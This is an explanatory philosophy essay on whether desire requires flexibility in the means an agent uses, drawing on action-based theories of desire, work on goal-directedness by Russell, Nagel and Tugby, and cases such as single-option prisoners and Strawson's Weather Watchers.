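# Wanting without flexible behaviour: single-option, habitual and compulsive desire

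## What does it mean to say that wanting requires flexibility?

Desire, or wanting, is the state of mind of someone who would like a drink of water, longs to know what became of an old friend, or craves gin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates its typical effects with Nora, who wants tea. She usually makes herself a cup, feels the urge to make one if something delays her, finds the thought of tea pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it.

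People's bodies also do things that nobody wants, such as jerking a knee when a doctor taps it or sneezing during a concert. One natural way to distinguish these movements from actions that come from wanting is by flexibility. If Nora wants a hot drink and her kettle breaks, she boils the water in a pan, goes to a café, or knocks on a neighbour's door, whereas the knee makes the same movement whatever the person wants. Many philosophers hold that a state is a desire for some outcome only if the agent would use different means to that outcome as circumstances change. This requirement can be called the flexibility criterion.

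The criterion fits Nora well enough, but many other cases of wanting look much less flexible. Animals repeat the same routine every time, people act from habit, and addicts keep taking a drug they have sworn off. Whether such cases refute the criterion depends on what it requires, which depends on the theory of desire behind it.

### From trying to get to acting on beliefs

A person can want something without trying to get it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Janet has a sudden craving for a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she can't face going shopping. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" would therefore be too narrow as a definition. Philosophers usually define desire instead as a disposition, a tendency that may or may not show itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops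 it. On the simplest version, to desire p (a state of affairs, such as having a mango) is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. This is the plainest form of the action-based theory of desire, which has more adherents than any other theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

The plain form counts too many tendencies as desires. A woman who stutters has a tendency to act so as to stutter, so it would follow that she desires to stutter, though she may well hate it. By the same reasoning, any tic, twitch or reflex would count as a desire.

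The standard repair adds the agent's beliefs, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring p about. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva 2021) quotes a 1984 definition of this sort by Robert Stalnaker, on which someone who desires p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". The clause about true beliefs keeps mistakes from counting against the desire. If Janet walks to a shop that closed last year, she still wanted the mango, because the walk would have got her one had she been right about the shop. Pineda-Oliva, who defends the theory, loosens the definition in two places. Only the beliefs about how to get the thing need be true, and perceptions or memories can stand in for beliefs, which allows for a dog wanting something.

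Michael Smith, whom the encyclopedia credits with a very clear statement of the belief-involving theory, explains desire by contrasting it with belief. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) quotes the central passage from his 1994 book before attacking it. According to that passage, if a person sees that p is false, she will usually stop believing p. Her desire for p, by contrast, tends to endure, and she remains disposed to make p true. For Smith, desire is a functional role, a characteristic pattern of causes and effects. Lecture notes on his argument from MIT OpenCourseWare describe that role as a set of dispositions "to act in certain ways given certain beliefs".

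Flexibility comes into these definitions through beliefs, though none of them uses the word. Let B be Janet's present beliefs about mangoes, and M(B) the set of acts that would get her a mango if B were true. If she believes there is one in the fridge, M(B) contains walking to the fridge. If she believes that the fridge is empty and the shop is open, M(B) contains walking to the shop instead. On the belief-involving theory, she is disposed to do something in M(B), whatever B is. If a change in her beliefs removes the old act from the set, her act has to change too. Anyone who wants something in this sense will therefore vary the means as circumstances change, provided their beliefs about the means keep up.

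The argument could fail in two places. The first is Stalnaker's phrase "whatever they are". If it refers only to the beliefs the agent in fact has, then a state that would yield one act, suited to those beliefs and no others, could count as a desire. Variation follows only if the disposition has to hold across different beliefs the agent might come to have. The second is the assumption that the agent has more than one thing it could do. If M(B) contains the same single act under every belief the agent can form, the agent meets the definition and never varies anything. Flexibility therefore follows from the belief-involving theory only together with some ordinary facts about agents, namely that they learn and have options. A philosopher could accept the theory and still deny that flexibility is any part of what desire is.

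The wide reading does rule out the stutter as a case of wanting. The woman stutters whatever she believes about what causes stuttering, and if she learned that a certain pill would make it worse, she would not be inclined to take it.

The flexibility requirement may also help with a harder case, devised by Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and this belief makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way. She still does not want to double fault. The encyclopedia lists this as an objection to the belief-involving theory. But the theory's definition covers *whatever* actions the agent believes will bring about the result, and the player's nerves dispose her to only one way of serving. If she were reminded that stepping over the baseline is also a fault, she would presumably not feel drawn to do it. Her state lacks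 the range of actions that Janet's has. Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's theories avoid the objection differently. They hold that a desire is a state whose biological function is to bring about its own satisfaction, and causing a double fault is not the function of a belief about double faults.

Smith's claim that desires endure also faces a problem. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, a fan of the 49ers, an American football team, whose loyalties shift with recent results. She wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting this once she sees them losing. One can reply that Smith said only that a desire "tends to" endure. The case is still useful because it separates how long a desire lasts in the face of bad news from how many things the agent will try while it lasts. Sue might try many ways to help the team before she sees it losing.

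### Plasticity and persistence

The idea that purposive behaviour is varied behaviour predates these definitions, and much of it came from people studying animals and machines. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged reprint of a chapter published in 1945, the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell listed general marks of goal-directed activity. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal and usually continues if it does not. If one method fails, another may replace it, and if one falls short, another may do more to compensate. Organisms reach the same goal from different starting points and by different routes, so the end-state varies less than the way of reaching it. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. Russell meant these marks to cover wound healing and limb growth as well as behaviour, and he said they hold "normally, though not invariably".

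Russell gives examples of both flexible and inflexible persistence. *Stentor* is a single-celled animal that lives in a tube fixed to some surface. When an experimenter directs a stream of fine carmine particles at it, it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia, the tiny hairs that drive water past it, to throw them off. If that fails, it contracts into its tube again and again for ten or fifteen minutes, and finally breaks its attachment, swims off and makes a new tube elsewhere. The sparrows on Russell's own house built a nest in the roof gutter and, each time somebody swept it away, built another in the same place. This happened several times, and Russell counted it as persistence of a stereotyped and unintelligent kind.

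In the philosophy of science, R. B. Braithwaite (in 1953) and Ernest Nagel (in 1961) tried to turn such observations into an exact account of what a goal is. They hoped to do it without using any word like "aim" or "purpose", so that talk of goals would reduce to talk of causes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the two notions on which their accounts rest:

- *Plasticity*: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
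- *Persistence*: a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on its way to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated.

A hunting falcon shows both plasticity and persistence. It can make its way towards nearby prey from anywhere in a grassy field, which is plasticity. If the prey runs or an obstacle gets in the way, the falcon alters its flight, which is persistence. The human body shows both in keeping its temperature at 37°C, in warm and cold rooms and through sudden changes between them.

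In these definitions, the compensation has to work only "within a certain range", and every real creature's ability to compensate has limits. Russell reports that a dung beetle without its hind legs still rolls its ball, using its middle legs and the stumps, but that a beetle without its fore legs is helpless. Nobody would conclude that the beetle's activity had no goal before it lost its fore legs. Russell's notion of persistence is also looser than Tugby's, since it includes mere carrying on. Russell's sparrows made up for the loss of each nest, but they had no alternative when rebuilding kept failing, and the flexibility criterion requires one. "Flexibility" in the criterion thus covers plasticity by different causal paths, and persistence when the compensating change amounts to a new means.

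### Needed for desire, or enough for it

Even if wanting requires flexibility, plastic and persistent behaviour is not sufficient for having a goal. The behaviour of a marble in a bowl is plastic, because the marble reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistent, because it returns there when pushed away, but the marble has no goal. An observer therefore cannot infer a goal from such behaviour alone, and perhaps cannot infer a desire either.

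Nagel saw the problem and added conditions, chiefly that several independent variables must govern the system's behaviour. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau responds with a series of increasingly elaborate pendulums. One has a steel bob hanging above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism are independent of each other and both return the bob to its resting point, so the pendulum meets Nagel's condition on one natural reading. But adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough and that goals have to do with what is good for something.

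Even among mental states, flexibility would not be sufficient for wanting. A person who judges that she ought to visit her aunt may try the bus, then the train, then a lift from a friend, and some philosophers think such a judgement can move her without any desire. Intentions are flexible too. Pineda-Oliva holds that their special role is to monitor an action and adjust it as results come in.

None of this counts against the flexibility criterion, which is a claim that flexibility is necessary for desire, not that it is sufficient. The reply to the stuttering objection also uses only the necessity claim. A stutter is not a desire because it lacks something that every desire has. Pineda-Oliva relies on the same claim to separate desires from habits. As a child, he habitually paced up and down whenever he answered the phone. The ringing triggered the pacing, which always took the same form,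 whereas his desire to visit Canada in August can show itself in many situations and lead to many kinds of behaviour. Desires, he writes, "are not so rigid". The hard cases challenge the necessity claim, which is the only one at issue from here on.

### How much flexibility?

The necessity claim comes in at least four strengths, and an example that is fatal to one may be harmless to another.

On the actual reading, an agent wants something only if it actually varies its means of getting it. Nobody could hold this of every desire. Nora may get her tea at the first attempt every day, and Janet still wants a mango while she is asleep. Observed variation is very good evidence of wanting, but a theory that makes it a condition cannot account for desires that succeed at once or never lead to action. Braithwaite's account has a related fault, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. It ascribes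 goals on the basis of past successes, but some creatures pursue goals that they rarely or never reach.

On the *counterfactual reading*, the agent would vary its means if circumstances changed. The criterion above is worded this way, and this reading fits naturally with the belief-involving theory. Tugby introduces it with Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching would suit a hunt for a bird just as well as a hunt for a mouse. The fact that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared seems to settle which it was hunting.

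It is hard to decide which changes of circumstance should count in a test of flexibility. If only changes that the agent might realistically meet count, a creature with one means to its end may fail the test, however badly it wants the thing. If any change counts, including the gift of new powers, almost anything passes. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, uses this second problem to argue against the idea that desires must involve dispositions to act. If the triggering conditions are broad enough, he argues, it will always be possible to say that a person who wants something would bring it about if only she could. Tugby similarly concludes that the obvious counterfactual analyses of goals either face counterexamples or become vacuous. A disposition can also be present while the matching "would" statement is false, because something blocks its effect (a mask) or removes the disposition at the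 moment of testing (a fink). The MIT notes therefore warn against identifying dispositions with counterfactuals, though the two are closely related.

On the *capacity reading*, an agent meets the requirement if it can vary its means for some of its goals. The requirement applies to the agent rather than to each desire, so an otherwise flexible creature can have a perfectly rigid desire. People with habits and compulsions meet it easily, because they are flexible about most things, but a simple animal whose whole life is a few fixed routines does not. The woman who stutters meets it too. She varies her means to tea and mangoes as readily as anyone, so the capacity reading by itself gives no reason to deny that she wants to stutter. Anyone who falls back on this reading needs another response to the objection that flexibility was introduced to answer.

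On the normality reading, agents normally vary their means to what they want, but there can be exceptions. This applies Russell's phrase "normally, though not invariably" to desire. It makes the criterion defeasible, meaning that flexibility, or the lack of it, normally settles whether to speak of desire, but further facts can override it. Pineda-Oliva's version of the action-based theory is similar, since he holds that dispositions in general come with a proviso that conditions be normal. Unless something explains why a given case is an exception, such as an injury or a shortage of options, a defender of this reading could dismiss any counterexample. Proportional accounts of dispositions offer a related idea, that flexibility comes in degrees, according to the share of possible circumstances in which the agent would find a way to get what they want.

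The counterfactual reading entails the capacity reading, since an agent that would vary its means of getting tea can vary its means to something, but the capacity reading does not entail the counterfactual one. A single clear case of desire in a creature with no flexibility at all would refute both readings, while a rigid desire in an otherwise flexible person would refute only the counterfactual one. Neither case would refute the normality reading, because that would take a whole class of desires that are rigid as a rule.

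### Rigid about means, rigid about the end

One way to be "stuck" is to be rigid about means, that is, to keep doing the same thing even when it no longer leads to the outcome. For example, a man comes home every evening and flicks the switch in his hall, although he knows the bulb burned out a week ago.

A woman decides that following the opinion polls makes her miserable and wants to stop. She deletes the app from her phone, then looks up the polls in a browser. She blocks the site, then asks a colleague for the latest numbers. She is rigid about the end, since she keeps pursuing an outcome she wishes to give up. The same would be true of someone who keeps pursuing a thing after it has lost all value for him.

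The woman easily meets the flexibility criterion for wanting to know the polls, because her means of finding out are so varied. The criterion concerns only means, so a person who cannot give up an end is not a counterexample to it, whatever the case may show about that person's freedom or good sense. The man at the light switch does test the criterion. Either he does not want light when he flicks the switch, or he wants it but his wanting is temporarily unresponsive to what he knows about the bulb.

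### Rival theories and the hard cases

Philosophers who reject the action-based theory can be less strict about flexibility. On pleasure-based theories, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Stampe and Graham Oddie have each defended the theory that to desire p is for p to appear good to you, much as a face may look like a particular person's. On Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he locates in the brain's dopamine system.

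None of these definitions mentions action. If one of them is right, varied pursuit is at most something that desire usually causes, and wanting does not require it. Galen Strawson, who defends a pleasure-based theory, thinks that creatures with feelings but no dispositions to act at all are conceivable, and that they would have desires. Schroeder's theory allows desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel, a result the encyclopedia describes as likely to seem outlandish. These theories can be useful even to someone who accepts neither result, because pleasure and learning may still be evidence of what an agent wants when its behaviour is too rigid to reveal much.

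There are three kinds of hard case. In the first, the agent has only one means to what it wants, or none, so there is nothing to vary. Close to these are cases where the thing wanted is the act itself, such as Warren Quinn's imaginary Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees for no further purpose. In the second, the agent follows a set routine although it may have alternatives, as when an animal repeats a sequence that has stopped working or a person acts from habit. The third is compulsive wanting, as in addiction and in the rituals of people who feel driven to repeat an act against their own judgement. In compulsive cases it is often unclear whether the means, the end or both are rigid, and therefore whether the case bears on the criterion at all.

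## Can someone want something when only one means, or none, is available?

A prisoner in a bare cell can get water only by pressing a call button, so she presses it whenever she is thirsty and a guard brings a cup. She wants water, even though someone watching her on camera for a month would see the same act repeated, with none of the varied pursuit that the flexibility criterion seems to require.

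Agents can lack options for different reasons, and the reason matters more than the lack itself, so cases like hers don't refute the criterion as easily as they seem to.

### Four ways to have one option

The prisoner's surroundings limit what she can do. She knows how to fill a glass at a tap, and would do it if her cell had one.

Paralysis can limit the means a person has of getting what they want. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him with locked-in syndrome, awake and thinking but almost completely paralysed. He could still blink his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when a helper reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. It is hard to say how many means Bauby had. He had about one if we count kinds of movement, but thousands if we count requests, because he could spell out anything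 to anyone willing to recite the alphabet. A patient whose nurses understood only one signal, a blink meaning "water", would be a clearer example of someone with a single means.

An agent may also know of only one means when others exist. A visitor to an unfamiliar town wants to get back to her hotel and knows only the way she came, although three other streets would take her there.

Finally, an agent may have only one routine built in. Imagine a small animal that lives on a hillside and crawls downhill whenever its body gets dry. Water collects at the bottom, so this usually works. The animal has no other response to dryness and cannot learn one, so if the only puddle is uphill, it crawls away from it and dies. *Stentor*, by contrast, has several ways of dealing with a stream of irritating particles.

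A criterion that required actual variation would imply that the prisoner, the patient and the visitor do not want what they are obviously trying to get. The counterfactual reading correctly implies that they do. The prisoner would use a tap if the cell had one, the visitor would take a shortcut if a passer-by told her about it, and the patient would pick up the glass himself if he regained the use of his hands.

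Milligan raises the worry that almost anything passes the test if any change at all is allowed. Giving a paralysed man back the use of his hands is a large change, so it may seem unfair to count it. But Milligan does not press the worry here. He holds that a paralysed person is still an agent and keeps her dispositions, and that she is frustrated partly because she has dispositions that do not lead to actions.

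There is also a principled reason to count the change. Giving the patient the use of his hands doesn't determine what he does with them. He could wave, scratch his nose or knock the glass over, so if he drinks, that is because of a state he was already in. The hill animal is different. To give it a second response to dryness, an engineer would have to choose the response, and could as easily make the animal curl up as climb towards the puddle. Whatever it then did would reflect the engineer's choice and would be no evidence of what the animal had wanted before.

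Milligan adopts Galen Strawson's constraint on dispositions, which rests on a similar thought. The conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Even if Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, although it would applaud if somebody first organised it into him. The hill animal may already be a humble sort of agent, in which case the constraint does not strictly apply to it. But giving it a new routine goes wrong in much the same way, because the change would add what the test was supposed to find.

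So no fair test will show any flexibility in the hill animal. But the animal is a counterexample to the criterion only if it wants water, and that is much less clear than it was for the prisoner.

### Two agents, one button

Behaviour that looks the same can come from wanting or from something else. Suppose Ada and Ben live in identical cells, each with one button that delivers a cup of water. Ada presses hers because she is thirsty and believes that it will bring water. Ben presses his because long training has made him do so whenever a light above the button comes on. The light comes on every few hours, about as often as Ada gets thirsty, so a log of button presses would look the same for both.

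| Change | Ada, pressing from thirst | Ben, pressing from training |
|---|---|---|
| The button moves to the opposite wall | Looks for it and presses it there | Presses the bare wall where it used to be |
| A second button appears, and each of them sees it deliver water | Uses whichever is nearer | Goes on using the old one |
| The button jams | Tries again, thumps it, shouts for the guard | Makes his usual press each time the light comes on |
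| The button needs more force | Pushes harder, up to a limit that depends on her thirst | Pushes as hard as usual and gets nothing |

These entries show only what the two descriptions imply, and real agents are messier. Ben's column assumes that training tied his response to a particular place and movement. If it had tied the response to the look of the button, he would follow the button across the room, and moving it would no longer distinguish him from Ada. Ada might also give up on a jammed button immediately if she were only slightly thirsty. Adding a second button bears most directly on the flexibility criterion, because it is the only change that offers another means of the same kind and leaves the old one working. Ben's failure to use it would still prove little by itself, since Ada might also stick with the old button out of caution.

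Even if nobody tampers with the buttons, Ada and Ben will soon behave differently. Ada's timing depends on her thirst, so she presses more often on hot days and after salty food, while Ben presses when the light comes on. Ada will get out of a warm bed to reach the button only if she is thirsty enough. She stops when she has had enough to drink or when the guard tells her that the pipes are empty, but Ben keeps pressing until the light stops. Psychologists test for this last difference with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unattractive and then see whether the animal still works for it. Without some check of this kind, researchers can learn little from a steady rate of pressing, including that of a rat whose cage contains nothing of interest but a lever that delivers cocaine.

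Timing, effort and stopping are therefore good evidence about an agent with one means, but they do not satisfy the flexibility criterion, because none of them involves using a different means. Simple mechanisms can show them too. The float valve in a toilet cistern opens when the water level drops, opens wider the lower the level gets, and closes when the tank is full, yet nobody thinks it wants the tank to be full. Timing, effort and stopping are stronger evidence in Ada's case because the state that makes her press at the right moments would also send her to the other button. If the hill animal crawled only when dry, crawled faster when drier and stopped when wet, it would be no different from the valve in this respect.

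An opponent of the criterion needs a creature that clearly wants something and clearly has only one way of pursuing it. The more firmly one insists that the hill animal has only a single routine, the weaker the case that it wants anything. The case would be stronger if the animal felt distress on dry ground and relief at the water's edge. Many people would then say that it wants water, but they would be judging by its feelings, in line with a pleasure-based theory of desire, and someone who accepts an action-based theory need not agree. The animal does not refute the criterion, but using the criterion to show that the animal wants nothing would assume what is in dispute.

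### Finks, masks and mimics

The counterfactual reading handles the cases of the prisoner, the patient and the visitor, but it has other problems. Philosophers of science found most of them while arguing about what it is for something to have a goal, and Tugby shows that the same problems reappeared decades later in arguments about dispositions such as fragility.

Tugby begins with the simplest counterfactual account of Scheffler's cat, which crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. On this account, the crouching has catching a mouse as its goal if and only if the cat would catch a mouse, adjusting its movements as necessary, should one come out. Scheffler saw that this account is too permissive. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if somebody put one down, so the account makes cream a goal of the crouching too. Tugby compares this to David Lewis's puzzle about a styrofoam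 dish. The dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck, because the noise would enrage a hater of styrofoam, who would come and tear it apart. Philosophers call such a case a *mimic*, because the "would" statement is true but the disposition is absent.

Mimics are cases in which an agent would do the right things without having the relevant goal. They do not undermine the claim that wanting requires flexibility, because that claim does not imply that doing the right things is enough for wanting. The cat may well want cream in a general way, just as Nora wants tea when she is busy with something else. The simple account is wrong about which of the cat's wants explains the crouching.

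Scheffler's problem is worse for the hill animal. If it wants anything, it could want water, damp soil, low ground or just to be going downhill, since each of these fits everything it does or would do. It is easier to tell what Ada wants, because she would try the opposite wall, a second button or a shouting match with the guard, and all that these have in common is that they might get her water. This may be the best argument for flexibility. An agent's different routes to an outcome show which outcome it is after, and that evidence is missing when it has only one route.

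Cases in which the goal is present but the "would" statement is false do threaten the criterion. The standard example is C. B. Martin's electro-fink, a machine attached to a live wire that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow into the conductor. This counts against the view that a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. Tugby gives a similar example of a cat hunting a mouse. If a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer it salmon, and the cat would forget about the mouse.

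Lowell Nissen gave similar cases in a 1981 criticism of Nagel's account of goals, more than ten years before Martin. In one, a man is determined to open a door but would give up if the lock looked forbidding. In another, a man wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Both men have goals, but neither would persist as Nagel's account requires.

The weightlifter is the less troubling case for a theory of desire. The flexibility criterion depends on whether an agent would *try* other means, not on whether they would work, and a man who injures himself in the attempt has tried. The man at the door is a real problem because he would not try anything else. His case is easy to adapt to single options. Suppose the prisoner has become so frightened of anything new that, given a second button, she would retreat to a corner and press neither. She wants water now, with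 one button, but she would not use a different means if she had one.

Finks usually work by changing something inside the object, so Lewis tried to deal with them by adding the proviso that the object keeps the relevant inner property for as long as the process takes. The cat that would be distracted by salmon counts as hunting the mouse, because it would catch the mouse if it stayed in its present psychological state long enough. By the same proviso, the man at the door counts as having his desire even if the sight of the lock would destroy it.

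It fails if the sight of the lock does not change his desire but frightens him into inaction. This would be a case of masking, which Tugby illustrates with Alexander Bird's example of a uranium pile. A pile above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods, inserted in time, absorb the radiation and prevent it. The rods appear to do this without altering anything inherent in the uranium, so a proviso about inner properties does not exclude them. Douglas Ehring describes a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and wounds its prey without killing it. If odd shadows cause the misses, they mask the bird's goal in the same way.

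Andrew Woodfield had already considered a more general repair in 1976, on behalf of theorists like Braithwaite whose approach he did not share. The repaired account states what the behaviour would lead to if there were no obstacles in the circumstances and nothing essential were missing. Tugby objects that nobody can specify what counts as an obstacle without spoiling the account. A complete list is impossible, because indefinitely many things could frustrate a cat. If an obstacle is whatever would prevent the outcome, the account becomes trivial, because it then amounts to the claim that the outcome "would occur, unless something happens which makes [it] not occur", which is true of any outcome. If an obstacle is whatever gets in the way of the agent's goal, the account is circular, because it uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is.

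How much this matters depends on what the counterfactuals are for. A trivial or circular account can't provide the reduction that Braithwaite and Nagel wanted, but the flexibility criterion is more modest. Someone who holds that wanting requires flexibility can add "unless something interferes" without having to define interference in other terms, just as people say a match will light unless it's wet.

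But the criterion then needs protection against excuses, or no rigid behaviour could ever count against it. A reasonable rule is that a claim of masking must identify the mask by evidence other than the rigidity itself, and that removing the mask should restore the flexibility without anyone having to build it in. The boron rods count as a mask, since engineers can pull them out. The prisoner's fear counts too, if reassurance would get her to use the new button. With the hill animal there is nothing to remove, so claiming that something hides its flexibility would be the kind of empty excuse Tugby complains about.

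### Goals as real properties

Tugby himself draws a different lesson, that the reductionists have the order of explanation backwards. They try to say what it is to have a goal by listing what the agent would do. On the realist alternative, the agent has a genuine property of being directed towards the goal, which can't be reduced to causal facts that leave goals out. When statements about what the agent would do are true, this property makes them true. A fink or a mask can make such statements false without removing the property, much as aspirin can bring down a fever without curing the infection.

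He suggests that the property may be a *power*, a disposition regarded as a real and irreducible feature of the thing that has it. Powers point towards their effects whether or not the effects ever occur, so a cat that never catches a mouse can still be hunting mice. Philosophers disagree about what this pointing is. Some liken it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist, and others treat it as a relation between properties. Kroll, in a 2017 paper that Tugby discusses, reverses the usual explanation and identifies being disposed to do something with being in a state directed at the end of doing it. Tugby's *Teleology*, a short book from the same year as his paper, uses powers to ground many cases of goal-directedness and adds a comparison with functions, since a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

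Single-option cases are easy for a realist. The prisoner's desire is a power she has now, and her bare cell only limits how much of it an observer can see. But flexibility still matters, because a realist must explain which powers are goal-directed. Salt has the power to dissolve, and few people would say that dissolving is its goal. Tugby suggests that goal-directed powers are powers of complex systems with a plastic and persistent profile: different starting points can activate them, and their possessors can find a way round certain obstacles. He leaves open how plastic and persistent they must be, and notes that with a low threshold most or even all powers would qualify. Whether the hill animal qualifies therefore depends on where one sets the threshold.

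Realism also doesn't help anyone find out what an agent wants. Two realists who disagree about whether a cat is hunting a mouse or a bird still have to watch what it does when a mouse appears. Some earlier writers proposed that an inner representation of the goal settles what the agent is after. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have such representations, which is a fair point about thermostats. The objection is weaker for desire, since a creature that wants a mouse must plausibly represent mice somehow. But the difficulty returns with creatures as simple as the hill animal, whose one routine gives an observer no reason to think it represents water.

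The realist account has another gap. People seem to want impossible things, but Tugby admits it is not entirely clear that a theory based on powers can accommodate such goals, since it is odd to attribute to anything a power to do the impossible.

### Wanting with no means at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples of desires that action is badly suited to satisfy. Someone might want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers, which it is not), want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Milligan's list includes wanting to fly like a bird, wanting the sun to shine on some distant date, and wanting the past to be different.

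The prisoner has a disposition to get water, but her surroundings limit how she can act on it. Her M(B), the set of acts that would bring about what she wants if her beliefs B were true, has one member. For somebody who wants pi to be rational and knows some mathematics, M(B) is empty. If she really has this desire but no disposition to act on it, the action-based theory of desire is false. The flexibility criterion would then lose its main support, because the argument for it began from that theory.

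One response is that these states are *wishes* rather than desires, where a wish is a related attitude without the same connection to action. This sounds right for pi but wrong for grief, in which, as Milligan points out, people want someone back and see that nothing can be done, but are not being whimsical. Milligan also argues that even a want that looks idle can be serious. He imagines two close friends, X and Y. X has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance detected on a distant planet, is H2O. Y wants his friend to be right, and once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. Y has no independent interest in the chemistry of remote planets and can do nothing about it, but his desire has what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness" from his concern for X.

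Calling all of these wishes raises a further difficulty. Suppose someone cuts the wire behind the prisoner's button and she finds out, so she now has no means of getting water. If having no means turns a desire into a wish, her desire became a wish when she heard the news, although she is exactly as thirsty as before. The obvious answer is that she still has a disposition to act, because she would drink if a cup appeared. That may well be so, but this answer treats her as still having a desire instead of calling her attitude a wish.

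Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, gives roughly this reply for a special group of cases. He calls a desire *self-passive* if it is for something to happen without the agent's help, such as a mother's desire that her daughter pass an exam on her own. Such a desire looks absurd on the action-based theory. If the mother is disposed to bring about what she wants, she will be disposed to help, but her help would prevent her daughter from passing on her own. Wall argues that these cases are not counterexamples, and that they no longer seem to be once we look closely at the content of the desire, the contexts in which people ascribe it, and what the theory claims.

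A disposition might survive here. The mother wants more than for her daughter to pass, and she can act on that desire by staying out of the room, hiding the answer sheet, or telling an over-helpful uncle to go home. So M(B) is not empty after all. The committee case is harder. If the candidate wants the committee to choose her whatever she does, then in her own view nothing she does in front of it will matter, so there is less for her to be disposed to do.

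Defenders of the action-based theory usually explain wants about the weather or the past in terms of what the person would do if she believed she could do something about them. Pineda-Oliva allows that one can want the temperature to drop, because one would try to lower it if one came to believe one could. Lauria (2017) rejects the theory but presents the same defence in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, using the example of Romeo, who wants to change the past but does nothing because he thinks it can't be changed. He would try if he thought otherwise.

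Milligan tries to block this move with a second constraint, that a disposition cannot be triggered by a change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring an outcome about. Without some such limit, he argues, one could say that Gandhi had a disposition to mass murder because he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and the time right. A person who would act only after acquiring a new belief about means has, at most, a disposition to *form* a disposition. Milligan acknowledges that some commentators on Strawson consider this distinction a quibble, citing Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998).

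The Gandhi example supports only half of the constraint. If Gandhi had come to think murder desirable, he would have been a different sort of man, but the visitor who learns of a shortcut to her hotel has the same aim and simply knows a better way to get there. If new beliefs about means could never count, she would have no disposition to take any road but the one she already knew. The belief-involving theory would then lose the feature that distinguished desires from stutters, which is that the act follows the agent's beliefs about what will work.

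Still, the appeal to other beliefs is more convincing in some cases than in others. A rumour about a thermostat is enough to make someone believe she could lower the temperature. Someone who believed she could change the past would have to be wrong about something fundamental, but we can more or less imagine what she would do. Someone who believed she could make pi rational would have to misunderstand what pi is, and it is not obvious that she would be pursuing the same thing as a person who understands pi and wants it to be rational. In this last case the counterfactual is too obscure to help the theory much, and this is also where talk of a wish is most natural.

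Lauria raises another problem. People normally stop wanting something once they believe they have it. Suppose Othello has just drunk a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. He no longer wants that drink, since he knows he has had it. But if dispositions that depend on odd beliefs about the past are enough for Romeo to want the past changed, Othello seems to have the same sort of disposition to go back and drink the same gin and tonic. The theory would then attribute to him a desire he no longer has. A defender could reply that a man with no further interest in a drink would not travel anywhere to get it, which seems at least as plausible as Lauria's verdict.

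### Creatures that cannot act

All of these people can do something, even if not about the matter in hand, but Strawson imagined creatures, the Weather Watchers, that are by nature incapable of any behaviour. They are intelligent, have feelings, and care a great deal about whether it rains. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that the story undermines the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's positive view that wanting has an internal relation to pleasure and displeasure.

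The locked-in patient once had hands, and if he got them back, what he did with them would depend on what he already wanted. A Weather Watcher, by contrast, would have to be made into an agent before it could behave at all, and Strawson's constraint forbids counting what it would do then. A defender of the action-based theory may not accept that constraint. She could say that what a Weather Watcher did with a new body would also depend on what it already cared about, so asking what it would do is as fair a test for it as for the patient. If, given arms, it would always cover its head when hoping for sunshine, something in it was already suited to guide action. It is hard to see what could settle whether that something is a disposition to act or only a state that could be turned into one.

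Lauria's own example avoids this complication, because it concerns a person who used to act. Romeo has a kind of depression that has deprived him of every disposition to act. He still wants Juliet to fare well, no stronger desire gets in the way, and he believes that he could help her. Lauria insists that the depression has "damaged the motivational system" rather than merely masked a disposition that is still there. He adds that studies of Parkinson's disease, and of akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients are awake but hardly move or speak, suggest that some patients are inert in this way yet seem to have desires. He holds that desires explain why people are motivated, so a desire and a motivation cannot be the same state, and that to want something is to represent it as what ought to be.

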